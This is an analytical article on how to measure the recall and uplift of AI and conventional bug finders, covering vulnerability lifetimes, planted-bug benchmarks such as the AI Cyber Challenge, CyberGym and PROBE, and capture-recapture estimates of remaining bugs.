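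Testing improves software very slowly when some bugs are much harder to find than others. If all bugs were equally hard to find, the chance that the next test fails would drop exponentially. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, point out that in large systems it drops only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tests so far. They show that a mixture of bugs with widely varying failure rates can produce this pattern over a long stretch of testing, because as the easier bugs are removed, slightly harder ones cause most of the remaining failures.

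If the failure rate halves between the 1,000th test and the 2,000th, then under exponential decay it would halve eight more times by the 10,000th, to 1/256 of its level at the 2,000th. Under the 1/t pattern it would fall only to a fifth of that level. Heavily tested code can therefore still contain many bugs, nearly all of them hard for that kind of testing to reach.

### How long vulnerabilities last

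The IBM data cover failures of all kinds. The closest equivalent for security flaws is a record of how long they stay in a codebase while people search it. Ozment and Schechter (2006) compiled one for OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*. They identified the vulnerabilities present in version 2.3, released in May 1998, that had become known by November 2005.

OpenBSD's developers audited the system extensively for security before version 2.2 and fixed many vulnerabilities. Version 2.3 still contained at least 87 others, counting closely related ones as one. Finding half of those 87 took 2.6 years from the release. The true median is longer, since there were presumably some vulnerabilities that nobody had found by 2005. Some may still be there, given what Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026.

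Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Depletion would produce such a fall, but so would a loss of interest in old code. Ozment and Schechter note that vulnerability reports don't show how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Effort can matter a lot. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner looked for diminishing returns and found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and to the web server Apache Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

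In other software, the rate at which people find vulnerabilities has not clearly declined. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that this rate stays constant for long periods. Ozment and Schechter say that three of the four operating systems he analyzed showed no convincing decline. They also consider his data less precise than theirs about when each vulnerability entered the code.

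Shi, Zou and colleagues (2022) later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They conclude in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both became less vulnerable, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

New code can put easy bugs back into a well-audited project. In the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied, up to 39% of the lines were newer than version 2.3. Fixes can add bugs too. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) cites experiments in which one in seven corrections was itself faulty. A finder that does well on a heavily audited project may have found most of its bugs in recent code that nobody had audited yet. Evaluators can check this by looking up when each bug was introduced, which curl's vulnerability records show.

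Vulnerabilities also last for years in other open-source software. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied eleven projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* According to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average, with about two years for the browser Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives a typical time of 218 weeks before disclosure, or just over four years. GitHub warns that this is probably an overestimate, because advisories often list every version up to a certain one as affected.

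Other estimates are shorter. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large 2017 study by Li and Paxson that calculated the median lifespan of security bugs in each project. The median of those medians was 438 days. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the vulnerabilities remained unfixed for more than a year. Medians are usually lower than averages for data like these because a few very old bugs pull the average up. All of these figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

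A bug can go unfound for years without being hard to find. OpenSSL's vulnerabilities may have lasted seven years because they were unusually subtle, or because few people were looking for them. Even an obvious bug could survive ten years in code that nobody read, whereas a bug that has survived ten competent audits is probably hard for that sort of auditor to spot.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. But a particular program could still have only a few vulnerabilities, because the theorem is about procedures that must work on every program.

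If Spring is right after all and the pool of bugs is infinite, recall stops being useful, because any finite yield is a negligible share of the pool. Uplift would still be useful, because an evaluator can divide one finder's yield by another's as long as both are finite. Miller's models allow infinitely many bugs if their rates of discovery add up to a finite number, which happens when the rates fall fast enough from one bug to the next. Each finder's expected yield is then finite.

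### Different tools leave different bugs

The example with finders A and B treats difficulty as a property of the bug, but difficulty also depends on who is looking. Hatton points out that testing finds only bugs that make software fail when it runs, while people who read the code can find the others too. For example, a bug in code that never runs can't cause a failure, but a reader may spot it at once. A third of IBM's bugs almost never caused failures, so they were very hard for users to run into, but some of them may have been easy for a reader to see.

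Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. They analysed results from 27 computer science students who checked the code and 36 who tested what the programs did. Each of the two programs contained eight faults, based on real ones, that either method could detect. In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

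The miss rates for each fault make it possible to work out how well a second person would do on the faults that a first person left in that program:

| Method | Recall on all the faults | Recall after someone has checked | Recall after someone has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 56% | 42% | 64% |
| Testing | 51% | 59% | 33% |

Checking is slightly better on the original program, but once somebody has checked the code, a tester will find 1.4 times as many of the remaining faults as another checker. If somebody has tested it, a checker will find 1.9 times as many as another tester. In the other program, testing also becomes better than checking after a first check, by a smaller margin. With only eight faults per program, the exact figures aren't reliable, but they show that an earlier search can reverse the ranking of two finders.

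For the same reason, using two different methods once each can find more faults than using the better method twice. In the second program, two checks would leave 25% of the faults and two tests would leave 33%, but one of each would leave 18%. Brady and colleagues describe a similar experience in commercial software development. A debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but another tester who is then given the "tested" software often finds important bugs quite quickly.

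Years of fuzzing remove many of the bugs that fuzzers can reach and leave most of the others. On such code, an AI finder that reads source code may find many more bugs than a fuzzer, even if the two would do equally well on code that nobody had fuzzed. The earlier fuzzing accounts for part of that difference.

Earlier AI scans probably have a similar effect on AI finders, and may have had one on AISLE's August search of curl. A company's next model may also miss some of the same bugs as its earlier ones. The strength of this effect depends on how much models differ in which bugs they detect, and the evidence from Echo's and Cloudflare's comparisons is mixed.

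### Is heavily audited code the only fair test?

Evaluators could test AI finders only on heavily audited code. A and B find the same share of the easy bugs, so including them only makes the two finders look more alike. The hard bugs are also the ones that matter for some important decisions, such as whether a model has reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

Hardened targets are a good choice for that purpose, but results on them can be badly misleading about other code. Suppose finder C has a 30% chance of detecting each easy bug and a 20% chance of detecting each hard one. After A's first two searches, C would find about 19 of the remaining bugs, nearly as many as B's 21 and far more than A's 8. But on the original pool, C would find only 50 bugs, compared with 85 for A and 100 for B. A maintainer who chose C over A because of the hardened test, and then ran it on code that nobody had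 audited, would find 35 fewer bugs than with A.

A real finder could easily behave like C. Its harness might direct the model towards subtle flaws, or discard simple ones on the assumption that somebody has already reported them.

Hardened code also puts finders that resemble its earlier auditors at a disadvantage. Even in the simple example, B's uplift over A would be 2.5 instead of 2.8 if B had done the two earlier searches. The effect was much larger in the railway experiment, where whether testers or checkers came out ahead depended on which group had gone first.

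Low yields also make measured uplift less reliable. A's expected yield of 8 in its third search would typically vary by two or three bugs through luck alone. If B found exactly its expected 21, its measured uplift could therefore fall anywhere between about 2 and 4. Luck matters much less on the original pool, and the easy bugs there reveal C's weakness.

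## Can a test use targets whose bugs are already known?

Finders A, B and C were easy to compare because the example stated how many bugs there were. In practice, an evaluator can get a known set of bugs by planting them in a target before the test. Another way is to test finders on an old version of some software and check their reports against the bugs that people have since fixed. Both methods give the evaluator a list of bugs, hidden from the finder, to measure recall against.

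### Planted bugs

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in the early 1970s, as a way to estimate how many real ones a program contained. Suppose an evaluator plants 50 bugs in a target, and a finder reports 40 of them along with 12 native bugs, meaning bugs that were there already. The finder's recall on the planted bugs is 40/50, or 80%. If it is just as good at detecting native bugs, the 12 it found are about 80% of the native pool, so that pool held about 15 bugs and 3 remain. With S bugs planted, s of them found, and n native bugs found, the estimate is

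native pool ≈ n × S / s

Chance makes this estimate less exact than it looks. A finder that reports 40 of 50 planted bugs could easily have a true detection probability of 67% or 89%, so the native pool could contain between about 13 and 18 bugs.

A bigger error arises if the planted bugs are easier to find than the native ones. Suppose the finder detects 80% of planted bugs but only 40% of native ones. If there are 30 native bugs, it finds 12 and misses 18. The evaluator sees the same counts as before and estimates that there are 15 native bugs and that only 3 remain. In general, the estimated total is off by a factor equal to the ratio of the two detection probabilities, and the evaluator can't detect the error from the counts.

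Such an error is likely in heavily audited code, because earlier searches have removed most of the easy native bugs but none of the planted ones. After A's first two searches in the earlier example, 4 easy bugs and 90 hard ones were left. If an evaluator planted equal numbers of easy and hard bugs, A would find 42.5% of the planted bugs and about 8 native ones. Mills's formula would then give an estimate of fewer than 20 native bugs, when there are actually 94.

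An evaluator who only wants to compare two finders doesn't need the formula, since both face the same planted bugs. But one finder's uplift over the other on planted bugs may not carry over to native bugs. B's uplift over A would be 1.18 on the planted bugs and 2.8 on the native bugs in the same code.

Planting realistic bugs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. LAVA, a 2016 system, inserted thousands of memory errors into existing C programs. Many triggered only when part of the input matched a particular number, and fuzzer developers soon built tools that were very good at passing that sort of check. Magma, from 2020, instead took real bugs that developers had fixed and put them back into recent versions of the same software. Those bugs are more natural, but an AI model's training data may include descriptions of them.

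### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test with planted bugs so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched real C and Java projects for vulnerabilities and tried to fix them. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%. These percentages depend on an accurate count of the planted vulnerabilities. DARPA originally gave the total for the final as 70, which would have made recall 77%.

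The 86% is the combined recall of all seven systems, since a vulnerability counted if any of them found it. The pool was also fairly easy. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the competition's code, logs and planted vulnerabilities. The organisers had written most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on historical flaws, so that the AI models could not have seen them in training. Some were mainly meant to test patching or the handling of duplicates, and a few were backdoors labelled "flag".

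Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzing on the parts of the software where planted vulnerabilities could be reached. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, which is good evidence that they could do more than fuzz. However, 15 of those 22 were in challenges where the organisers had pointed the systems to specific recent changes, so they had much less code to search.

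The mix of planted bugs strongly affected the comparison with fuzzing. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C, so the competing systems could have found at most a third more. In Java, fuzzing found only 4 of 23, while the systems found at least 14, more than three times as many. These ratios aren't true uplifts, because the budgets differed (each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models). But if the organisers had planted more Java bugs and fewer C bugs, the AI systems would have looked much better relative to fuzzing without any change in their skill.

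The systems also found native vulnerabilities, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' count. Applying Mills's formula to these counts gives native pools of 21 and 29, which would leave only three or four undiscovered vulnerabilities in all 24 projects. Those estimates must be too low, because curl, one of the 24, alone had six flaws that predated the competition by years and that its maintainers fixed in September 2026.

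The formula fails here because the systems were far less likely to find a native vulnerability than a planted one. All the curl challenges concerned recent changes, so a system had little reason to search the rest of the code. To get credit, a system also had to supply an input that made the software crash or otherwise misbehave in a way the organisers' tools could detect. Those tools would probably miss a flaw like curl's failure to enforce a certificate check.

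Reliability affected the results too. Several systems stopped working partway through the roughly 143-hour final, one because its main scheduling server ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues couldn't use the logs to separate the effects of such outages from a lack of skill. A maintainer choosing a tool would want its recall to reflect outages, but a researcher measuring how well the underlying model finds bugs would not.

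### What the tested model receives

Several benchmarks use old vulnerabilities, which are easier to collect than planted ones. Only some of them test whether a model can find a bug, because others describe the bug to the model first.

| Task | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, main task | Code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one |
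| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end task | Code and the tools to build it | An input that causes a crash, and a fix that stops it without breaking the software's tests |
| BountyBench, Detect task | Code, a running copy of the system and user logins | An exploit that at least one known fix blocks, or that visibly damages the system |

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. In the main task, Level 1, the agent has to reproduce a flaw from a description that includes details such as its approximate location, type and cause. This skill is useful for checking bug reports, but it is not the same as finding bugs. Level 0 gives the agent only the code, while Levels 2 and 3 add information such as where the program crashes and how developers fixed the flaw.

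CyberGym's headline scores are for Level 1. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark came out in June 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that scores are about as high as its flaws allow. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug, and frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any crash counts. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well AI finds vulnerabilities in source code.

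*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a hint helps. It tested eight agents on 40 vulnerabilities in 25 systems. Each vulnerability had earned its discoverer a reward. In the Detect task, which comes with no hints, the best agent found 5 of the 40 (12.5%) in up to three attempts each. The rewards for everything the eight agents found came to $9,700, and this total rose to $18,705 when the researchers told the agents only the general category of each flaw. All eight used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score much higher.

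*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a test of discovery. It contains 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, and its end-to-end task gives agents no information about them. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found and fixed some bug in 65.9% of tasks, but its fix stopped the reference vulnerability in only 22.2%. The figures were 43.8% and 20.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 37.9% and 15.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agents received an input that triggered the bug and a log of the crash, each fixed between 83% and 87% of the vulnerabilities, so finding the bug was much harder for them than fixing it. Companies have since released stronger models.

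The 65.9% figure is the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 found at least one bug. It isn't recall, because it also depends on how many bugs the code contains. A finder with a 10% chance of detecting each bug would succeed 10% of the time on code with one bug and about 65% of the time on code with ten. The 22.2% figure isn't recall either, and could be too low, because an agent can finish the task by fixing any bug. If each target had ten bugs and a perfect finder picked one at random to fix, it would fix the reference vulnerability only 10% of the time.

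These tests may also not have been fully blind. In the typical successful run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent first reads a description of the vulnerability, which the end-to-end task is supposed to withhold.

Models may also remember old vulnerabilities and their fixes from training. Shi and colleagues checked for this by comparing success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the older ones and 18.8% on the newer ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but GPT-5.2's drop is large enough that memory remains a concern. The check also counted success on any bug, not just the reference vulnerability. Opus 4.5 stopped the reference vulnerability in fewer than half of its successes, so memory could have affected results on reference vulnerabilities more than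 the overall scores show.

### PROBE and the bugs maintainers fix

In *PROBE*, published in October 2026, Paina, Müller and colleagues test discovery across whole projects and cover bugs of all kinds. They froze 20 open-source projects written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on January 1, 2025, then went through the 13,254 changes that maintainers made over the next 18 months. With the help of language models, they picked out 4,296 changes that fixed bugs, traced each bug back to the frozen code, and discarded any introduced later. This left a reference set of 2,457 bugs.

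These bugs had survived whatever searching each project had been through by 2025, so they don't share the main weakness of planted bugs. When the researchers checked 100 of the list's entries by hand, they rejected 12, for reasons such as a description that contradicted the code. If that share is typical, even a perfect finder would have a recall of only about 88%.

The agents searched the frozen code a few files at a time, without internet access or the project's later history. A language model then compared their findings with the reference set. It counted two reports as the same bug if fixing the cause of one would also fix the other. The model agreed with experts on nearly all test pairs.

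GPT-5.6 Sol, at its "high" reasoning setting, had the best recall, finding 512 of the 2,457 bugs (20.8%). The table gives results for the nine models that searched all 20 projects, each at its standard setting in the study. Precision is the share of findings that match a bug in the reference set. Validity is the share of a sample of 100 findings that a panel of AI judges confirmed as real bugs, excluding findings on which the panel reached no verdict.

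| Model | Findings | Recall | Precision | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 71% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 6,029 | 15.8% | 7.0% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,867 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,093 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 93% |
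| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |

The tenth model, Claude Opus 5, was run on only five of the projects to limit costs. On those five, its recall was 21.2% and its precision was 10.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Precision never exceeded 8.1% on the full set, but most of the other findings were not false alarms. The panel confirmed about 85% of the sampled findings, including 84% of those that matched nothing in the reference set. The judges had to demonstrate each bug with a working example before confirming it.

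The 85% may still be somewhat too high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43, and so judged 75% of the findings with a clear verdict to be valid. The panel's figure for the same 180 was 86%. In all nine cases where the two reached opposite verdicts, the panel accepted a finding that the researcher rejected. Even at 75%, the great majority of the real bugs that agents reported were missing from the reference set.

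Precision measured against an incomplete list is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a maintainer would have to read. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash have nearly the same precision, but the panel judged about 5% of Sol's findings and about 27% of Gemini's to be wrong. Some of the unmatched bugs will presumably join the list as maintainers fix more bugs, but the researchers project that even a perfect predictor of those fixes would reach a precision of only 26% to 47%.

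### Different kinds of bugs

The agents' findings also differ from the maintainers' fixes in kind. Paina and colleagues had language models sort both into 33 types. The largest differences, in percentage points, were these:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled edge value, such as an empty list or zero | 9.1% | 13.9% |
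| Faulty text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| No code for a kind of input that should work | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The agents' bugs resembled one another much more than they resembled the maintainers' bugs. A reader can notice a wrong comparison from a few lines of code, but noticing a missing lookup entry requires knowing what the software is supposed to support. Users run into such gaps when they try something that ought to work, and many of them then complain. About 11% of the maintainers' bugs appeared only in a particular environment, such as one operating system, compared with about 5% of the agents'. Bugs that somebody had to see on the screen made up 3.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 0.7% of the agents' findings.

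Even within a single bug type, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with one another about six times as much as they did with the maintainers' fixes.

PROBE's recall figures are therefore a good measure of how well agents find the bugs that maintainers go on to fix, but they may not reliably measure bug finding in general. They are fairer for comparing agents, because the agents' findings are distributed in similar ways. A finder that ran the software the way users do might score much higher without finding more real bugs.

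The mismatch also makes it hard to estimate how many bugs the projects contained. If the reference bugs served as planted ones, Mills's formula would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's results. Judging by its validity rate, the model found about 6,300 real bugs, including any duplicates. Its recall was 16.9%, so the formula would give a total of about 37,000 bugs in 1.1 million lines of code. This estimate could be too high, because agents seem to be worse at finding the kinds of bugs that maintainers fix than other kinds. It could also be too low, because some bugs are too obscure for agents or maintainers to notice.

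### Did the models remember the fixes?

The fixes in PROBE's reference set are public, so models could have seen them in training. Seven of the ten models have published knowledge cutoffs, which range from January 2025 to May 2026, all within the 18 months. A model trained on data up to January 2026, for example, could have seen fixes from 2025 but not from spring 2026. If memory helped, such a model should find more of the bugs that maintainers fixed before its cutoff.

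Paina and colleagues ranked each project's bugs by fix date and tested whether the ones agents found were fixed unusually early or late. They found no significant tendency in any of 27 runs after correcting for the number of tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came closest to significance, finding somewhat more of the early-fixed bugs (p = 0.008 before the correction, 0.204 after).

This test works best for models whose cutoff is near the middle of the period. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a cutoff of January 2025, can have seen hardly any of the fixes, so one would expect an even spread. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 have no published cutoff and came out after the period ended, so they may have seen every fix. Memory could then help equally with early and late fixes, and the test would not detect it. All three had higher recall than GPT-5.4, whose cutoff was August 2025. Still, a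 model that remembered most of the fixes should have found far more than 16% of the bugs.

If testers plant new bugs in secret, a finder can't have memorized them, at least until somebody publishes them. But a finder that has the original code, or has memorized it well enough, could find the planted bugs by comparing the original with the altered code.

### Bugs that somebody has already found

Every historical list leaves out the bugs that nobody has found. In the earlier example, A's first search of the original code found 80 easy bugs and 5 hard ones. If an evaluator used those 85 as the reference set and ran both finders on the original code again, A would report 64 of them on average and B 65. B's uplift would be almost 1, compared with 1.18 on the full pool, because the list has few of the hard bugs that B is better at finding.

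The same thing could happen with real benchmarks. CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E take their vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, so they consist mostly of memory errors that a fuzzer has already triggered. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a vulnerability in such projects, so some of these errors took a lot of fuzzing to find. But a benchmark built this way contains no flaws that only a careful reader would notice, and AI finders may have their largest advantage over fuzzers on such flaws. Bugs taken from reward programmes and maintainers' fixes come from a wider range of searchers, but they too are limited to what those people found.

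A fixed list of known bugs can even penalise a finder for discovering a new one. While trying to reproduce the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, agents accidentally triggered 10 previously unknown ones. An input earns credit only if it stops causing a crash after the intended flaw is fixed, so an agent that submitted one of these discoveries failed the task.

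## Can the overlap between finders show how many bugs remain?

Evaluators can try to estimate how many bugs are missing from a list of known ones by having two finders search the same target separately and counting the bugs that both report. The smaller the share of bugs that both report, the more bugs probably remain unfound. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many of the next catch are marked.

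### Estimating a total from two searches

Suppose finder X reports 30 bugs in a target, finder Y reports 24, and 12 bugs appear in both reports. X found 12 of Y's 24 bugs, or half. If Y's bugs are typical of the bugs in the target, X found about half of them all, so the target contains about 60 bugs. Together the finders reported 42 distinct bugs (30 + 24 − 12), which leaves about 18 that neither found.

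In general, if X reports n₁ bugs, Y reports n₂, and m are the same, X's recall is about m/n₂, and

pool ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. Mills's formula is the same calculation with planted bugs in place of one finder's reports. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits a researcher named Basin with replacing the planted bugs with a second tester in 1973.

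The estimator gives no answer if the two finders have no bugs in common, and when they have only a few, it is too high on average. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces both problems by adding one to each count:

pool ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For X and Y, this gives about 59 bugs, with a standard error of about 8. The 95% range is about 42 to 75, and a total of 42 would mean that no bugs remain. So even if every assumption holds, an overlap of 12 bugs is too small to show whether the finders missed many bugs or hardly any.

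The estimated pool also gives each finder's recall, here about 50% for X and 40% for Y.

### Why similar finders give low estimates

The estimator assumes that the target doesn't change between the searches, that neither search influences the other, and that each finder is equally likely to detect every bug. It also assumes that every reported bug is real and that the evaluator can tell when two reports describe the same one. Running both finders on the same version of the target satisfies the first assumption. According to Briand and colleagues, the assumption of equal detection probability needs the most attention.

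Write p for X's chance of detecting a particular bug and q for Y's. If the searches are independent, the chance that both detect it is p × q. Averaged over the pool,

mean of p × q = (mean of p) × (mean of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive if bugs that are easy for X tend to be easy for Y too, and negative if they tend to be hard for Y. The Lincoln–Petersen formula treats it as zero. If it is positive, the overlap is larger than it would be with zero covariance, so the estimate is too low. If it is negative, the estimate is too high.

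The pool of 100 easy and 100 hard bugs shows how large the error can be. Finder A has an 80% chance of detecting each easy bug and a 5% chance of detecting each hard one, while B's chances are 80% and 20%. Add a finder D with A's strengths reversed, 5% on the easy bugs and 80% on the hard ones. On average, the results are:

| Pair of searches | Bugs reported by each | Bugs in common | Estimated pool | True pool |
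|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A again | 85 and 85 | 64.25 | 112 | 200 |
| A and B | 85 and 100 | 65 | 131 | 200 |
| A and D | 85 and 85 | 8 | 903 | 200 |

The error in the number of bugs left is even larger. A's two runs find about 106 distinct bugs, so the evaluator would conclude that 7 remain when the real number is 94. A's recall would appear to be 76% instead of 42.5%.

For two independent runs of one finder, the covariance is the variance of that finder's detection probabilities across bugs, which can't be negative. Running the same finder twice therefore tends to give an estimate that is too low, and the error grows as those probabilities vary more.

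### Models for more than two searches

With more searches, an evaluator can drop some of these assumptions. Briand and colleagues describe four models from biology:

| Model | Do bugs differ in difficulty? | Do finders differ in ability? |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | No | Yes |
| Mh | Yes | No |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

Lincoln–Petersen is an estimator for Mt. In Mth, the chance that a finder detects a bug is the product of a number for the finder and a number for the bug, so a better finder has the same relative advantage on every bug. Briand and colleagues point out that even Mth does not cover finders that specialise in different kinds of bugs, as A and D do and as real fuzzers and code readers may.

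Two common methods for Mh use the number of bugs that only one run reported. Let K be the number of distinct bugs after t runs, f₁ the number that turned up in exactly one run, and f₂ the number that turned up in exactly two. A formula developed by Anne Chao gives a lower bound:

pool ≥ K + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Bugs that turn up in nearly every run reveal little about those that no run has found. The bugs seen only once or twice are the closest available match, so Chao's formula relies on them. The jackknife, from Burnham and Overton, instead leaves out each run in turn and checks how many distinct bugs disappear from the total. Its simplest version is

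pool ≈ K + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁

Applied to repeated runs of A on the 200 bugs, the two methods give these results on average:

| Runs of A | Distinct bugs found | Chao's lower bound | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 | 112 | 127 |
| 5 | 123 | 147 | 139 |
| 10 | 140 | 200 | 168 |

Chao's bound reaches the true total after ten runs because, by then, A has found all the easy bugs and the rest are equally hard to find. Real bugs vary much more in difficulty. In the IBM data, a typical bug in the rarest group took thousands of times as much use to appear as one in the most common group. Ten runs would find hardly any of the rarest group, so the bound would remain too low. Neither method can count bugs that a finder has no chance of detecting.

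### The record in software inspections

Software engineers have tested these methods mostly on inspections, in which several people separately read the same document or code and list the defects they find. According to Briand and colleagues, Eick and colleagues were the first to apply the methods to inspections, in the early 1990s. Eick's group used Mt but had no document with a known number of defects to check their estimates against. They asked the inspectors, who thought the estimates seemed plausible, but this is weak evidence because inspectors don't know how many defects they have missed.

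Briand and colleagues tested overlap-based estimates of the number of defects on eight versions of requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each version contained 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read it. The researchers grouped these readers into every possible team of two to six and compared the resulting estimates with the known totals.

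Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, every method either missed by more than 20% for the typical team or sometimes produced wild overestimates. The jackknife's median error with three inspectors was −27%. Chao's methods had median errors closer to zero but sometimes failed badly, and the worst estimate with three inspectors was fifteen times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife with at least four inspectors. The median error didn't improve much with more than four.

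A 27% error in the estimated total can mean a much larger error in the number of defects left. If a document has 30 defects and a team finds 18, an estimate 27% too low would put the total at 22. The team would then expect to find 4 more defects when 12 remain.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was little experience of using capture-recapture estimates in practice. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and instead preferred methods based on sample coverage. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* also favoured these methods, which needed the fewest inspectors to give accurate estimates.

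Coverage is the share of all expected detections that belongs to bugs already found. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which six batches of reports contain 22 detections of 12 distinct bugs. Seven of those bugs appear in only one batch, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 7/22, or 68%. Dividing 12 by 68% gives about 18 bugs in total, and adjusting for some bugs being harder to find than others raises the estimate to 24.

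That study covers 218 projects in which companies paid online testers to try out software. During the second half of each project, the median error in the predicted number of bugs was below 3%. But *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used the same 218 projects and concluded that capture-recapture did not work well for deciding when to stop. A simpler rule, stopping after a long enough run of reports with no new bug, worked better. Both studies treat the bugs that testers eventually found as the total, so an estimate can look accurate even if it misses every bug that nobody found.

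### Vulnerabilities that two people find

About a decade ago, the security specialist Dan Geer proposed applying capture-recapture to vulnerabilities. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, explain the idea with frogs. If a biologist marks 41 frogs, then catches 62 and finds marks on 6 of them, the pond holds about 424. (With Chapman's correction, it holds about 377.)

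Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one is real progress if a program has six, but makes almost no difference if it has six thousand. Spring quotes Geer as believing vulnerabilities are scarce enough that someone could corner the world market in them.

Aggarwal and Singh also describe a version for searches where developers fix the bugs in between. If two searches of equal strength find n₁ and then n₂ bugs,

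pool ≈ n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

With 80 bugs in one search and 60 in the next, the estimate is 320. This formula has the same weakness as Lincoln–Petersen. A would find 85 bugs and then about 21, which again gives an estimate of 112. The second search finds fewer bugs only because developers have fixed the ones both searches would have detected, so the drop from 85 to 21 equals the overlap.

Aggarwal and Singh then imagine an AI system that finds 800 vulnerabilities and then 720, which gives a pool of 8,000, and they conclude that vulnerabilities were probably always dense. These figures are hypothetical, so they are poor support for the conclusion. In the real Firefox scans, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview then found 271. The formula gives a pool of about minus two for those scans because the two searches were nowhere near equal in strength.

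Researchers have measured how often a second person independently finds the same vulnerability, but their results disagree. In 2005, Ozment put the rate at just under 8%, based on Microsoft's security bulletins. In 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year. The same year, RAND estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a private stockpile annually. Under Lincoln–Petersen, RAND's rate would imply a pool about 18 times the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a year.

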